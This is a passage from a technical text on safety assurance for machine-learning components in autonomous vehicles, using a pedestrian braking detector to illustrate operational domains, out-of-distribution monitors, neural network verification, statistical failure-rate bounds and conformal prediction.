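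The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, so the system's domain was not the main problem.

A defender of human-written domains can also argue that $D$ only has to lie inside $C$, so developers can leave a wide margin. If the network starts to fail in moderate rain, they can limit $D$ to light rain without knowing exactly where the failures begin. A margin can exclude failures near the edge of the domain, but not those well inside it, such as a failure caused by a mural on a sunny street.

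Another defence is that people have to be able to use the description. A driver can understand "no heavy rain", a regulator can question it, and engineers can verify the rule that enforces it. Dario and colleagues note that a rule about the values of individual neurons would be opaque and reveal little about the system's safety. Ryan and McDermid accept this in part, which is why their proposal ends with a description for safety analysts. The dispute is about whether people can describe in words the holes inside a domain once they have found them. If they can, interrogation would improve human-written domains. If many of the holes can be described only by listing pixel values, neither side has a way to state where the system works.

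### Causal models of the environment

Simon Burton, who earlier wrote with Rueß about the loss of complete specifications, has since proposed a more disciplined way of choosing the conditions. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) recommend causal models of the environment and the system. They say these models allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) develop a machine-checkable version that combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links to define when a system can operate safely.

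A structural causal model expresses each variable as a function of its direct causes, with a noise term for everything the model leaves out. A small one for the braking detector might be

$$K = f(\text{light}, \text{rain}, \text{lens}, \text{coat}, \text{wall}, U_K), \qquad M = g(K, O, U_M)$$

where $K$ is the contrast between the pedestrian and the background, $O$ is the share of the pedestrian's body that something hides, $M$ is whether the detector misses the pedestrian, and the $U$ terms are noise.

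With a flat list of conditions, the developers have to think of dusk, tunnels and a dirty lens separately. In the causal model, all three lead to a miss by lowering the contrast. If they affect the detector only through contrast, a requirement about contrast covers all three, as well as other causes of low contrast that nobody thought of. The developers can then look for a way to measure contrast and choose tests that vary it directly. They can also trace a requirement back to its reason, which helps when a reviewer asks why the domain excludes heavy rain but allows dusk.

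The diagram itself may still be wrong. Physics and experience can support the equation for $K$, but $g$ describes a trained network. If the network also responds to the pattern on a coat, regardless of contrast, the diagram needs another arrow, but nobody has a reason to draw it until a test reveals the effect. Until then, the effect is hidden in $U_M$. So a causal model can show that the requirements are complete for the causes in the diagram, but not that the diagram contains all the causes. Ryan and McDermid's objection applies here too, because people choose the variables. Burton and colleagues say only that a combination of methods may partly close the gaps in assurance.

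### Noticing that the car has left its domain

Even a correctly defined domain gives no protection if the car keeps driving outside it without detecting that it has left. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay inside its intended domain. The seventh stage of SACE covers what happens when a system leaves its domain.

Developers begin by describing the conditions outside the domain and the hazards these could cause. They then work out how the system will recognise the boundary, often by a substitute measurement. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car's domain includes a maximum intensity of rain, which the car checks with the sensor that controls its automatic wipers. The car leaves autonomous operation when the wipers switch to their rapid setting, which happens before the rain reaches the maximum. A drone that can safely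 fly in winds below 15 km/h might likewise use a limit of 12 km/h, to allow for noisy and delayed readings.

It can be hard to detect when a system crosses its boundary. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a vehicle that may drive in fog only if visibility is at least 10 metres, it is daytime and the speed is below 60 mph, so several sensors have to agree. Rain can turn to sleet and then to snow with no clear moment of change. Readings near the limit can also make a system switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". If the braking detector's light readings fluctuated this way under a row of trees, the car could wait for several seconds of steady daylight before switching the detector on again. SACE requires developers to examine how the system approaches and crosses the boundary in both directions, and whether it could recognise each approach or crossing too early, too late or by mistake.

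The developers must also decide what the system does when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, which SACE calls a minimum risk strategy. A submarine robot that has gone too deep can correct the problem by rising, but a car has no control over rain. The system could instead hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 500 metres in that time.

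The driver of the car with the braking detector is already steering, so the simplest response to heavy rain is to switch the detector off and show a warning, but this may not be the safest. The driver sees less in heavy rain, and a detector that misses more pedestrians than its requirement allows might still find some that the driver doesn't. It might also brake more often for pedestrians who aren't there. Outside $D$, the safety case no longer supports using the detector, but determining whether the car is safer without it requires separate evidence.

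### How out-of-distribution detectors work

Rain sensors and speedometers can detect an exit from $D$, but they can't detect a gap in $C$ on a dry day at 40 km/h. To look for such gaps, engineers add an out-of-distribution detector, a runtime monitor that gives each input a familiarity score and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. The "distribution" is the range of inputs that the training data represent and how often each kind occurs.

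Many of these detectors get the score from the trained network itself. A typical image classifier first turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $e(x)$, and then turns the features into a probability for each class $c$. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe two common scores:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x), \qquad s_{\text{dist}}(x) = -\min_c \, (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

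The first is the network's confidence in its most likely class. The second measures how far the image's features are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class in the training data. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary, so a deviation counts less in directions where large deviations are common.

Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A network can make an uncertain prediction about a familiar input, such as a blurred figure that could be a person or a post, and a confident prediction about an unfamiliar one. Distance between features has a different weakness, because training only rewards features that help to separate the known classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from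 dogs, so it gave them similar features. The distance score achieved an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

They also made the test unfairly favourable to the distance score by using examples of the unfamiliar images to choose which features to compare. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images could work worse for another, and developers don't know in advance what the system will encounter. Larger models, more training data and combinations of the two scores did not solve the underlying problem.

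The detectors may still be useful despite this criticism. A score that measures something slightly different from the intended property can still correlate with that property. How strong the correlation is, and whether it is strong enough for a safety case, are empirical questions.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Researchers commonly report a figure called FPR95. *ALOOD* (2026), which concerns unfamiliar objects in laser scans of roads, defines it as the share of unfamiliar objects that the monitor accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. Some researchers instead set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and then count false alarms. Readers have to check which version a paper uses, because a low value means few missed unfamiliar objects under the first definition and few false alarms under the second.

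*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses the reversed version for systems trained by trial and error. With the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalous readings, the best detector raised alarms on 37.8% of normal ones. Even a much lower rate could be impractical in a car. If a monitor gives false alarms on 5% of frames and the camera takes 10 frames a second, the driver would get one every two seconds on average.

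Results also depend heavily on the test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) evaluates 21 detectors on a deliberately hard set of images, and the lowest FPR95 for any combination of detector and network was 64.4%. One network averaged 21.2% on other test sets and 65.0% on this one. Errors in test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. When the researchers used cleaned versions of 11 popular test sets, the average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. If a developer quotes a single benchmark figure in a safety case, a reviewer can therefore raise the obvious defeater that the unfamiliar inputs on the road may be harder than those in the benchmark.

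Driving benchmarks have further weaknesses for the braking example. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) compares 206,339 detections of familiar objects in driving images with 2,382 and 1,312 detections in two collections of general photographs that contain no familiar objects. A monitor might do well partly by telling one collection from another. The benchmark also includes only objects that the detector has reported. The most important failure is the braking detector missing a pedestrian entirely, and such a monitor would then have nothing to score.

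The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is more useful for a safety case, because it counts how many of the network's errors each monitor catches. They compared three types:

- A domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are inside the declared landing cone.
- An out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training data.
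- An "out-of-model-scope" monitor looks at the network's internal values. It stores the ranges that these took when the network was right during training, and rejects detections that fall outside them.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of them, under a strict standard for locating the runway. The rates below follow from the published results:

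| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal percentages of wrong and correct results. The domain and out-of-distribution monitors did hardly better. In this experiment, knowing that an image was outside the landing cone or looked unusual barely helped predict whether the network would get it wrong. The monitor that checked the network's internal values was better at separating errors from correct results, but it still missed four in five errors. With all three running, the system rejected about 41% of images, and its error rate on the rest was only 2.5 percentage points lower than with no monitor.

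The monitors were deliberately simple, and the domain monitor had no information about weather or light, so more sophisticated monitors could do better. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

When strong artificial noise was added to the images, the network was wrong 82% of the time. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, which is the right response to a malfunctioning camera. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors, probably because the noise had disturbed the internal values it relied on. When medium fog was added instead, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 76% of the images that the network got wrong and 79% of those it got right, so it detected the fog but did not distinguish the network's errors from its correct outputs.

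Using several frames can make a monitor more reliable but slower to respond. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor for software that predicts how other road users will move. The monitor compares each prediction with what happened and raises an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. Its designers can choose a longer average time between false alarms, but the monitor will then generally take longer to detect a real change. The braking detector has less than four seconds to act, so it can't wait for much evidence.

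An alarm also has to lead to some action, and in an emergency braking system both braking and not braking can be dangerous. Borg and colleagues gave SMIRK an out-of-distribution detector, which they call a safety cage, to prevent ghost braking. When the network detects a pedestrian in an image that doesn't resemble the training data, the cage rejects the detection and the car doesn't brake. This makes sense if the unfamiliar object is a traffic cone, but if it is a child in a carnival costume, the detection may be correct, and the cage would cancel braking that could have saved the child.

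## Predictability: foreseeing outputs, states and failures

The assessor's second question was what the braking detector would do. Someone might want to predict its exact output for a frame, a set of states the car will never leave, how often the detector will miss a pedestrian, or whether to trust the output it has just given.

Exact outputs are the least useful of these to a safety case. A copy of the network can reproduce them once the frame exists, but only if it does its arithmetic the same way as the original. Computers round numbers, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. This causes trouble at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that prove properties of neural networks, where a tool may report an input that makes a network break a rule, but the organisers' software runs the same network on that input and gets an output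 that just complies. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, say they now fix the software versions and don't penalise discrepancies of up to 0.0001. A difference that small would rarely change a braking decision, but it could for a frame very close to the threshold.

### States the system never leaves

A safety case can often do without exact outputs if it shows that the car stays within a set of safe states. Rueß and Burton express this for emergency braking as a safety invariant:

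$$EB(S) \subseteq S$$

$S$ is the set of known safe states, and $EB$ is the effect of emergency braking on the car's state. Braking that starts in $S$ keeps the car in $S$. If this holds for one step of braking, it holds for any number of steps, because each step starts in $S$. The set $S$ can include states that the driver could no longer handle, provided that automatic braking still can.

A simple version needs only two quantities, the distance $d$ to a stationary pedestrian and the car's speed $v$. If the brakes slow the car at a constant rate $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so $S$ contains every state in which $d \geq v^2/2a$. After $\tau$ seconds of braking, the car has travelled $v\tau - a\tau^2/2$ and its speed is $v - a\tau$. The distance it has to spare is then

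$$\left(d - v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2\right) - \frac{(v - a\tau)^2}{2a} = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

which is exactly what it had to spare at the start. At 50 km/h, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is about 12 metres. A car that starts braking 13 metres away stops about a metre short.

The proof depends on its assumptions about the road. On a wet surface that halves $a$, the stopping distance doubles to 24 metres, and the car with 13 metres to stop in is no longer in $S$. If a child runs out eight metres ahead, the car is outside $S$ before braking begins, and the invariant doesn't apply.

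This proof does not involve the neural network. $EB$ begins only if the detector reports the pedestrian, so an invariant for the whole system would need a proof about the network's output for every frame that could arise. Such a proof is much easier when the learned part is a controller with a few numerical inputs. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) looks for sets of this kind, which control engineers call forward-invariant, in AI-controlled systems. It uses a verification tool called α,β-CROWN, which takes a function, a box of possible inputs, a candidate set for the outputs and a time limit, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

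VNN-COMP includes a set of 12 problems taken from control tasks with two to six state variables. For each one, a tool must determine whether a network that certifies safe states satisfies both its constraints and forward invariance. Three tools solved all 12 in 2026. They proved the properties in six cases and found a violation in the other six.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Network verification is the general problem of proving that a network $f$ has some property $\psi$ for every input in a set $X$:

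$$\forall x \in X: \ \psi(f(x))$$

For the braking detector, $X$ might contain every version of one frame whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most one step on a 256-level scale. The property might be that the detector still reports the pedestrian. Testing can check only a sample of these versions, while a proof covers them all.

Neural networks are hard to verify because parts of them aren't linear. Most networks alternate weighted sums, which are easy to analyse, with a function such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) = \max(0, y)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of cases. Verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

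A small example, extended from one in Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, shows how tools cope. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The network computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$$

and the developers want to prove that $z$ never exceeds 2.5.

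The method that needs the least computation calculates the range of each number separately. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and $z$ is at most 4. That bound is correct but too loose, since $y_1$ and $y_2$ could both equal 2 only if $x_2$ were 1 and −1 at the same time. Separate ranges don't capture this shared dependence on $x_2$.

A better method, called CROWN, keeps the connection by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. Between −2 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y) \leq y/2 + 1$. Adding the two lines gives

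$$z \leq \frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \leq 3$$

This is still not enough, so the tool splits the problem according to the signs of $y_1$ and $y_2$. If both are positive, $z = y_1 + y_2 = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, $z$ equals its value, which is also at most 2. If neither is, $z$ is 0. The tool has therefore proved that $z \leq 2$, so the property holds.

All three bounds are correct, so a loose one can lead to the answer "unknown" but not to a false proof. But bounds get looser as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used separate ranges inside parts of a network, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 for a network with four layers and up to 792 for one with six. Splitting can recover the precision, but it creates more and more cases to check. α,β-CROWN combines straight-line bounds with splitting, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*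 (2026) describes how a graphics processor handles tens of thousands of cases at once.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for the hardware on many aircraft. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. From five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft, it scores five possible instructions, such as a left turn.

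*Reluplex* (2017) presented an algorithm that could verify these prototype networks, which were about ten times the size that earlier methods could handle. The algorithm gained much of its speed by splitting a ReLU into two cases only when necessary, but the original verification times still ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the same networks. Three tools answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 42 questions.

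ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof because its inputs are physical quantities. Engineers can therefore write requirements such as "if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for 'clear of conflict' stays within a fixed limit". Camera images don't provide such quantities, so for image networks engineers usually try to prove that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer.

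Tools have improved quickly on such questions. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, including these:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
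|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is almost 2,000 times the size of the transformers, but some of its questions are easier because they allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers contain functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the designers of that set had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the set might not reveal whether a tool "proves" false statements.

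Other work from 2026 reports similar results. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* reports experiments on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies properties of individual attention layers in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but not of the complete model. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to bound a network with one very wide hidden layer, though they could halve this by dividing the work between two processors.

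For the braking detector, the size of the set $X$ matters more than the size of the network. In one group of competition problems, an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in this group, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a car's camera moves much further than that between two frames. Another group tests whether a simplified object detector still finds the same object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of these 72 cases, on images of 52 by 52 pixels.

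Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. In one example from Ladner and colleagues, a classifier trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every pixel classified 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66%. For changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

Another approach is to describe changes in a scene by a few numbers. One set of competition problems attaches an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead. The generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image, and the verifier checks whether the network's estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools answered 20 of 21 questions, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples. Such a proof covers changes that people can describe, such as moving a pedestrian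 two metres to the left. It applies only to images that the generator can produce, so a reviewer would ask how well these match what the camera sees.

A reviewer should also ask whether the tool itself is correct. In the main track, the organisers recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. They recorded none for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

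### Failure rates from testing

Tests can provide direct evidence for the braking detector's requirement of at most one miss in 10,000 encounters. Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound on $p$, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

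30,000 encounters without a miss support a claim that the detector misses at most one in 10,000. If the true miss rate were higher, the detector would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a miss. The probability that the detector meets its requirement also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

The team will probably need a detector that is much better than the requirement. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 20,000 meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. One that misses one in 100,000 has a 74% chance. If a single miss occurs, the team needs about 47,000 encounters in total to support the same claim, and after two misses it needs about 63,000. These totals apply only if the detector stays the same. If the team retrains it to fix a miss, the count starts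 again.

Independence is often the weakest assumption. Suppose the 30,000 encounters come from filming 3,000 people ten times each, and whether the detector misses someone depends entirely on who they are. The team then has only 3,000 independent trials, which support a miss rate of one in 1,000.

The tests also have to reflect how often each kind of input occurs on the road. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) distinguishes the failure rate estimated from samples from the actual rate in operation. The usual estimate gives every sample the same weight, while the actual rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs. For example, suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in dry weather and 19 in 100,000 in light rain. On a test set divided equally between the two, it misses one in 10,000. In a month when 80% of encounters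 happen in the rain, it misses about 1.5 in 10,000, although the detector hasn't changed and the car hasn't left its declared domain.

### One failure in a billion hours

The same formula shows why testing can't support the most demanding requirements. Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule above, demonstrating this through testing would take about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would need 34 years, during which nobody could change the software.

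Two 1993 papers made this argument about conventional software. In one of them, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an observer who starts with no particular view of the failure rate. After $t$ hours without a failure, this observer can give the system only about an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. An observer who ends up much more confident must have started with strong beliefs, which need evidence of their own. Littlewood and Strigini examined other possible sources of evidence, including good development practices, experience with similar products and formal proof, and concluded that none could justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

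In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli also considered getting round the problem by combining separately written programs. Suppose two teams each write a program that fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if both programs do. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if even one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both programs, such as an ambiguous requirement, they will fail together at least once in 100 million hours. The only direct way to rule this out is to measure how often both fail together, which takes as much testing as the original problem.

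Later replies accept the arithmetic and try to justify the strong starting beliefs. One approach, which Strigini himself helped to develop, begins with the probability $\theta$ that the software has no fault capable of causing the failure. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo discuss it in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). Suppose the assessor assumes nothing about the failure probability $p$ if a fault does exist. After $n$ successful trials, the chance that the next one fails is then at most

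$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta} \max_p \, p(1-p)^n \approx \frac{1-\theta}{\theta e n}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The bound is small because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up already, while one that causes rare failures is unlikely to matter on the next trial. If $\theta$ is 90%, 30,000 successful trials bring the chance down to 1.4 in a million. An assessor who began by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely would put it at about 33 in a million. With the same 90%, reaching one in a billion for the next hour would take about 41 million failure-free hours, which 10,000 copies could complete in six months.

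The bound then depends on the evidence for $\theta$. For the short program that compares the time to collision with four seconds, a proof and a careful review might justify a probability of 90%. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent claim is that it could not miss a pedestrian anywhere in the declared domain. Few people would give that claim a probability much above zero, so the bound would be useless.

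Evidence from an earlier version may help more. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020), Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues study how far a good record for the old system can support claims about its replacement. Relying on that record requires justified confidence that the new system is no worse. Retraining can lower a detector's average miss rate while raising it for some group of pedestrians, so developers would need to check more than the average.

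A requirement of one miss in 10,000 encounters is far less demanding than one failure in a billion hours, and a large developer could test 30,000 well-chosen encounters. Showing that a complete self-driving car is safe is harder. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that such a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. This applies the same $3/n$ rule to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

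### Whether to trust a particular output

The car can't use a low average miss rate to decide how to respond to the shape in front of it. The detector attaches a confidence to each report, but reports with a confidence of 0.99 may not be right 99% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, converts such scores into decisions with a known error rate. It works with any network and doesn't require understanding the weights.

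Suppose the team records 999 encounters not used in training. For each one, it notes the highest confidence that the detector reached in time for braking to help. It sets the braking threshold at the tenth lowest of these values. The next pedestrian's value is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it is below the threshold only if it is among the ten lowest. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 1%.

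The general method produces a set of possible answers. It uses a score $s(x, y)$ that measures how badly an answer $y$ fits an input $x$, and calculates this score for $n$ examples whose correct answers are known. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. The method then keeps every answer that fits well enough:

$$C(x) = \{y : s(x, y) \leq q\}, \qquad P\big(y_{\text{true}} \in C(x)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

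This inequality is the coverage guarantee. A set that contains only "pedestrian" gives the car a single label to act on, while a set that contains both "pedestrian" and "lamp post" means the network can't distinguish the two at the chosen error rate. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but its sets will be large. In the braking example, a bad detector would need such a low threshold that the car would brake for shadows.

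The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 encounters is equally probable. This assumption is weaker than independence, but driving can easily violate it. If the team records its encounters in summer and the car drives in winter, the new encounters may tend to fall at the low end of the ranking.

Statisticians have developed versions that relax the assumption. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, reweight the recorded examples, which requires knowing how much more often each kind of input now occurs. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after each error. This works for forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, because the right answer is soon known, but when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and doesn't hit them, the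 error may never be discovered.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a detector could miss all of them, find everyone else and still satisfy a 1% limit on misses. The team could set a separate threshold for wheelchair users, but the car would have to recognise a wheelchair user before it could apply that threshold. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, a guarantee for every individual input would generally force the prediction sets to be uselessly large.

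The 1% is also an average over the recordings that the team might have made. With 999 encounters, the true miss rate for a given threshold will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The method still requires extensive testing. To guarantee the required rate of one in 10,000, the team needs at least 9,999 recorded encounters, because with fewer, the only threshold that satisfies the guarantee makes the car brake every time.

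Conformal prediction is therefore most useful for setting thresholds and for measuring uncertainty in conditions like those of the recordings. It is also used in network verification. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include conformal methods. NNV's developers say these methods scale better to large networks but give only probabilistic guarantees.

### Should predictability come before performance?

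*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a general measure of how well anyone can foresee whether a system will succeed. It separates the system's own task, such as driving to the mountains, from the task of forecasting whether the journey will end safely. The forecaster predicts a "validity indicator" $V$, which could be safety, correctness or any other measurable outcome. In the simplest case, the system's unpredictability is

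$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u), \, v\big)\right]$$

Here $i$ is the input, $s$ the system, $u$ the user and $v$ the outcome. $L$ is a penalty for a bad forecast, such as the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. $\mathcal{F}_b$ contains all the forecasters available for a budget $b$, and the formula takes the best of them. So if somebody finds a better way to forecast a system, it can become more predictable without changing. Some unpredictability may remain whatever the budget. If an outcome is truly random and occurs 70% of the time, even the best forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.21.

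The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a single measurement is enough to predict either. Predicting two others requires both measurements, and the last two have no obvious pattern. Passengers would have good reason to prefer a car whose failures they can foresee, even though all six perform equally well on average.

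Real systems also have patterns that a forecaster can use. In the Animal AI Olympics competition, artificial agents had to find rewards in simulated environments. Forecasting each agent's success from its average record gave a Brier score of 0.176, where lower is better. A model that also used the size, distance and position of the reward achieved 0.154. In another experiment, a small forecasting model screened data-formatting tasks for the language model GPT-3. It rejected tasks with less than a 1% predicted chance of success, which avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

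The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system predictably works. More exactly, the envelope is the largest part of the range of situations in which expected performance stays above one threshold and forecasting error stays below another. For the braking detector, the envelope would be an estimate of the competence region $C$.

The paper therefore argues that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. It acknowledges that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so developers have to aim for a good combination of the two. It also points out that a simple system's failures aren't necessarily predictable. A pedestrian detector that always reports an empty road is easy to understand and its output is certain, but predicting when it will be wrong requires solving the original problem of finding pedestrians.

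The strength of the argument depends on what people can do with the forecast. Suppose detector A misses one pedestrian in 10,000 with no pattern, while detector B misses 20 in 10,000, all of them when the sun is low and directly ahead. If a car with detector B can measure glare and slow to a speed at which the driver can cope, B may be the safer choice. If the car only shows a warning light and keeps its speed, B misses 20 times as many people as A, and foreseeing the misses doesn't help them. A delivery robot can wait for better conditions, but emergency braking is for situations with no time to do anything else.

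The choice of forecaster matters too. A network's own confidence is often informative, but it is available only after the network has run, and training a system to forecast its own success can conflict with training it to succeed. People can judge which questions are difficult, and language models make more errors on difficult ones, but people make poor use of this when deciding which answers to reject. A separate forecasting model avoids these problems, but it is another learned component, so the safety case would need evidence for it as well.

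### The uncertainty that remains

Proofs, failure bounds and coverage guarantees all come with precise numbers, which can hide how much depends on assumptions. Burton and Herd classify what remains uncertain with a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. Its first four levels apply to the braking detector's test results as follows:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example for the braking detector | How to express it |
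|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian, even if its miss rate is known exactly | Variance |
| 2 | The probability | Whether the miss rate is really below one in 10,000 after 30,000 successful encounters | Confidence interval |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Whether the test encounters resemble those on the road | Mostly judgement, sometimes with subjective probabilities |
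| 4 | How the problem is structured | What counts as a pedestrian, and which conditions affect the detector | Judgement only |

Burton and Herd assign each of these levels one of four grades of uncertainty. "Certainty" means full knowledge, "mild" uncertainty allows a precise judgement such as a probability, "severe" uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise one, and "ignorance" allows none. They call an argument strong only if its uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels. Another 30,000 encounters from the same streets would narrow the confidence interval at level 2, but they would reduce uncertainty only a little at level 3 and not at all at level 4.

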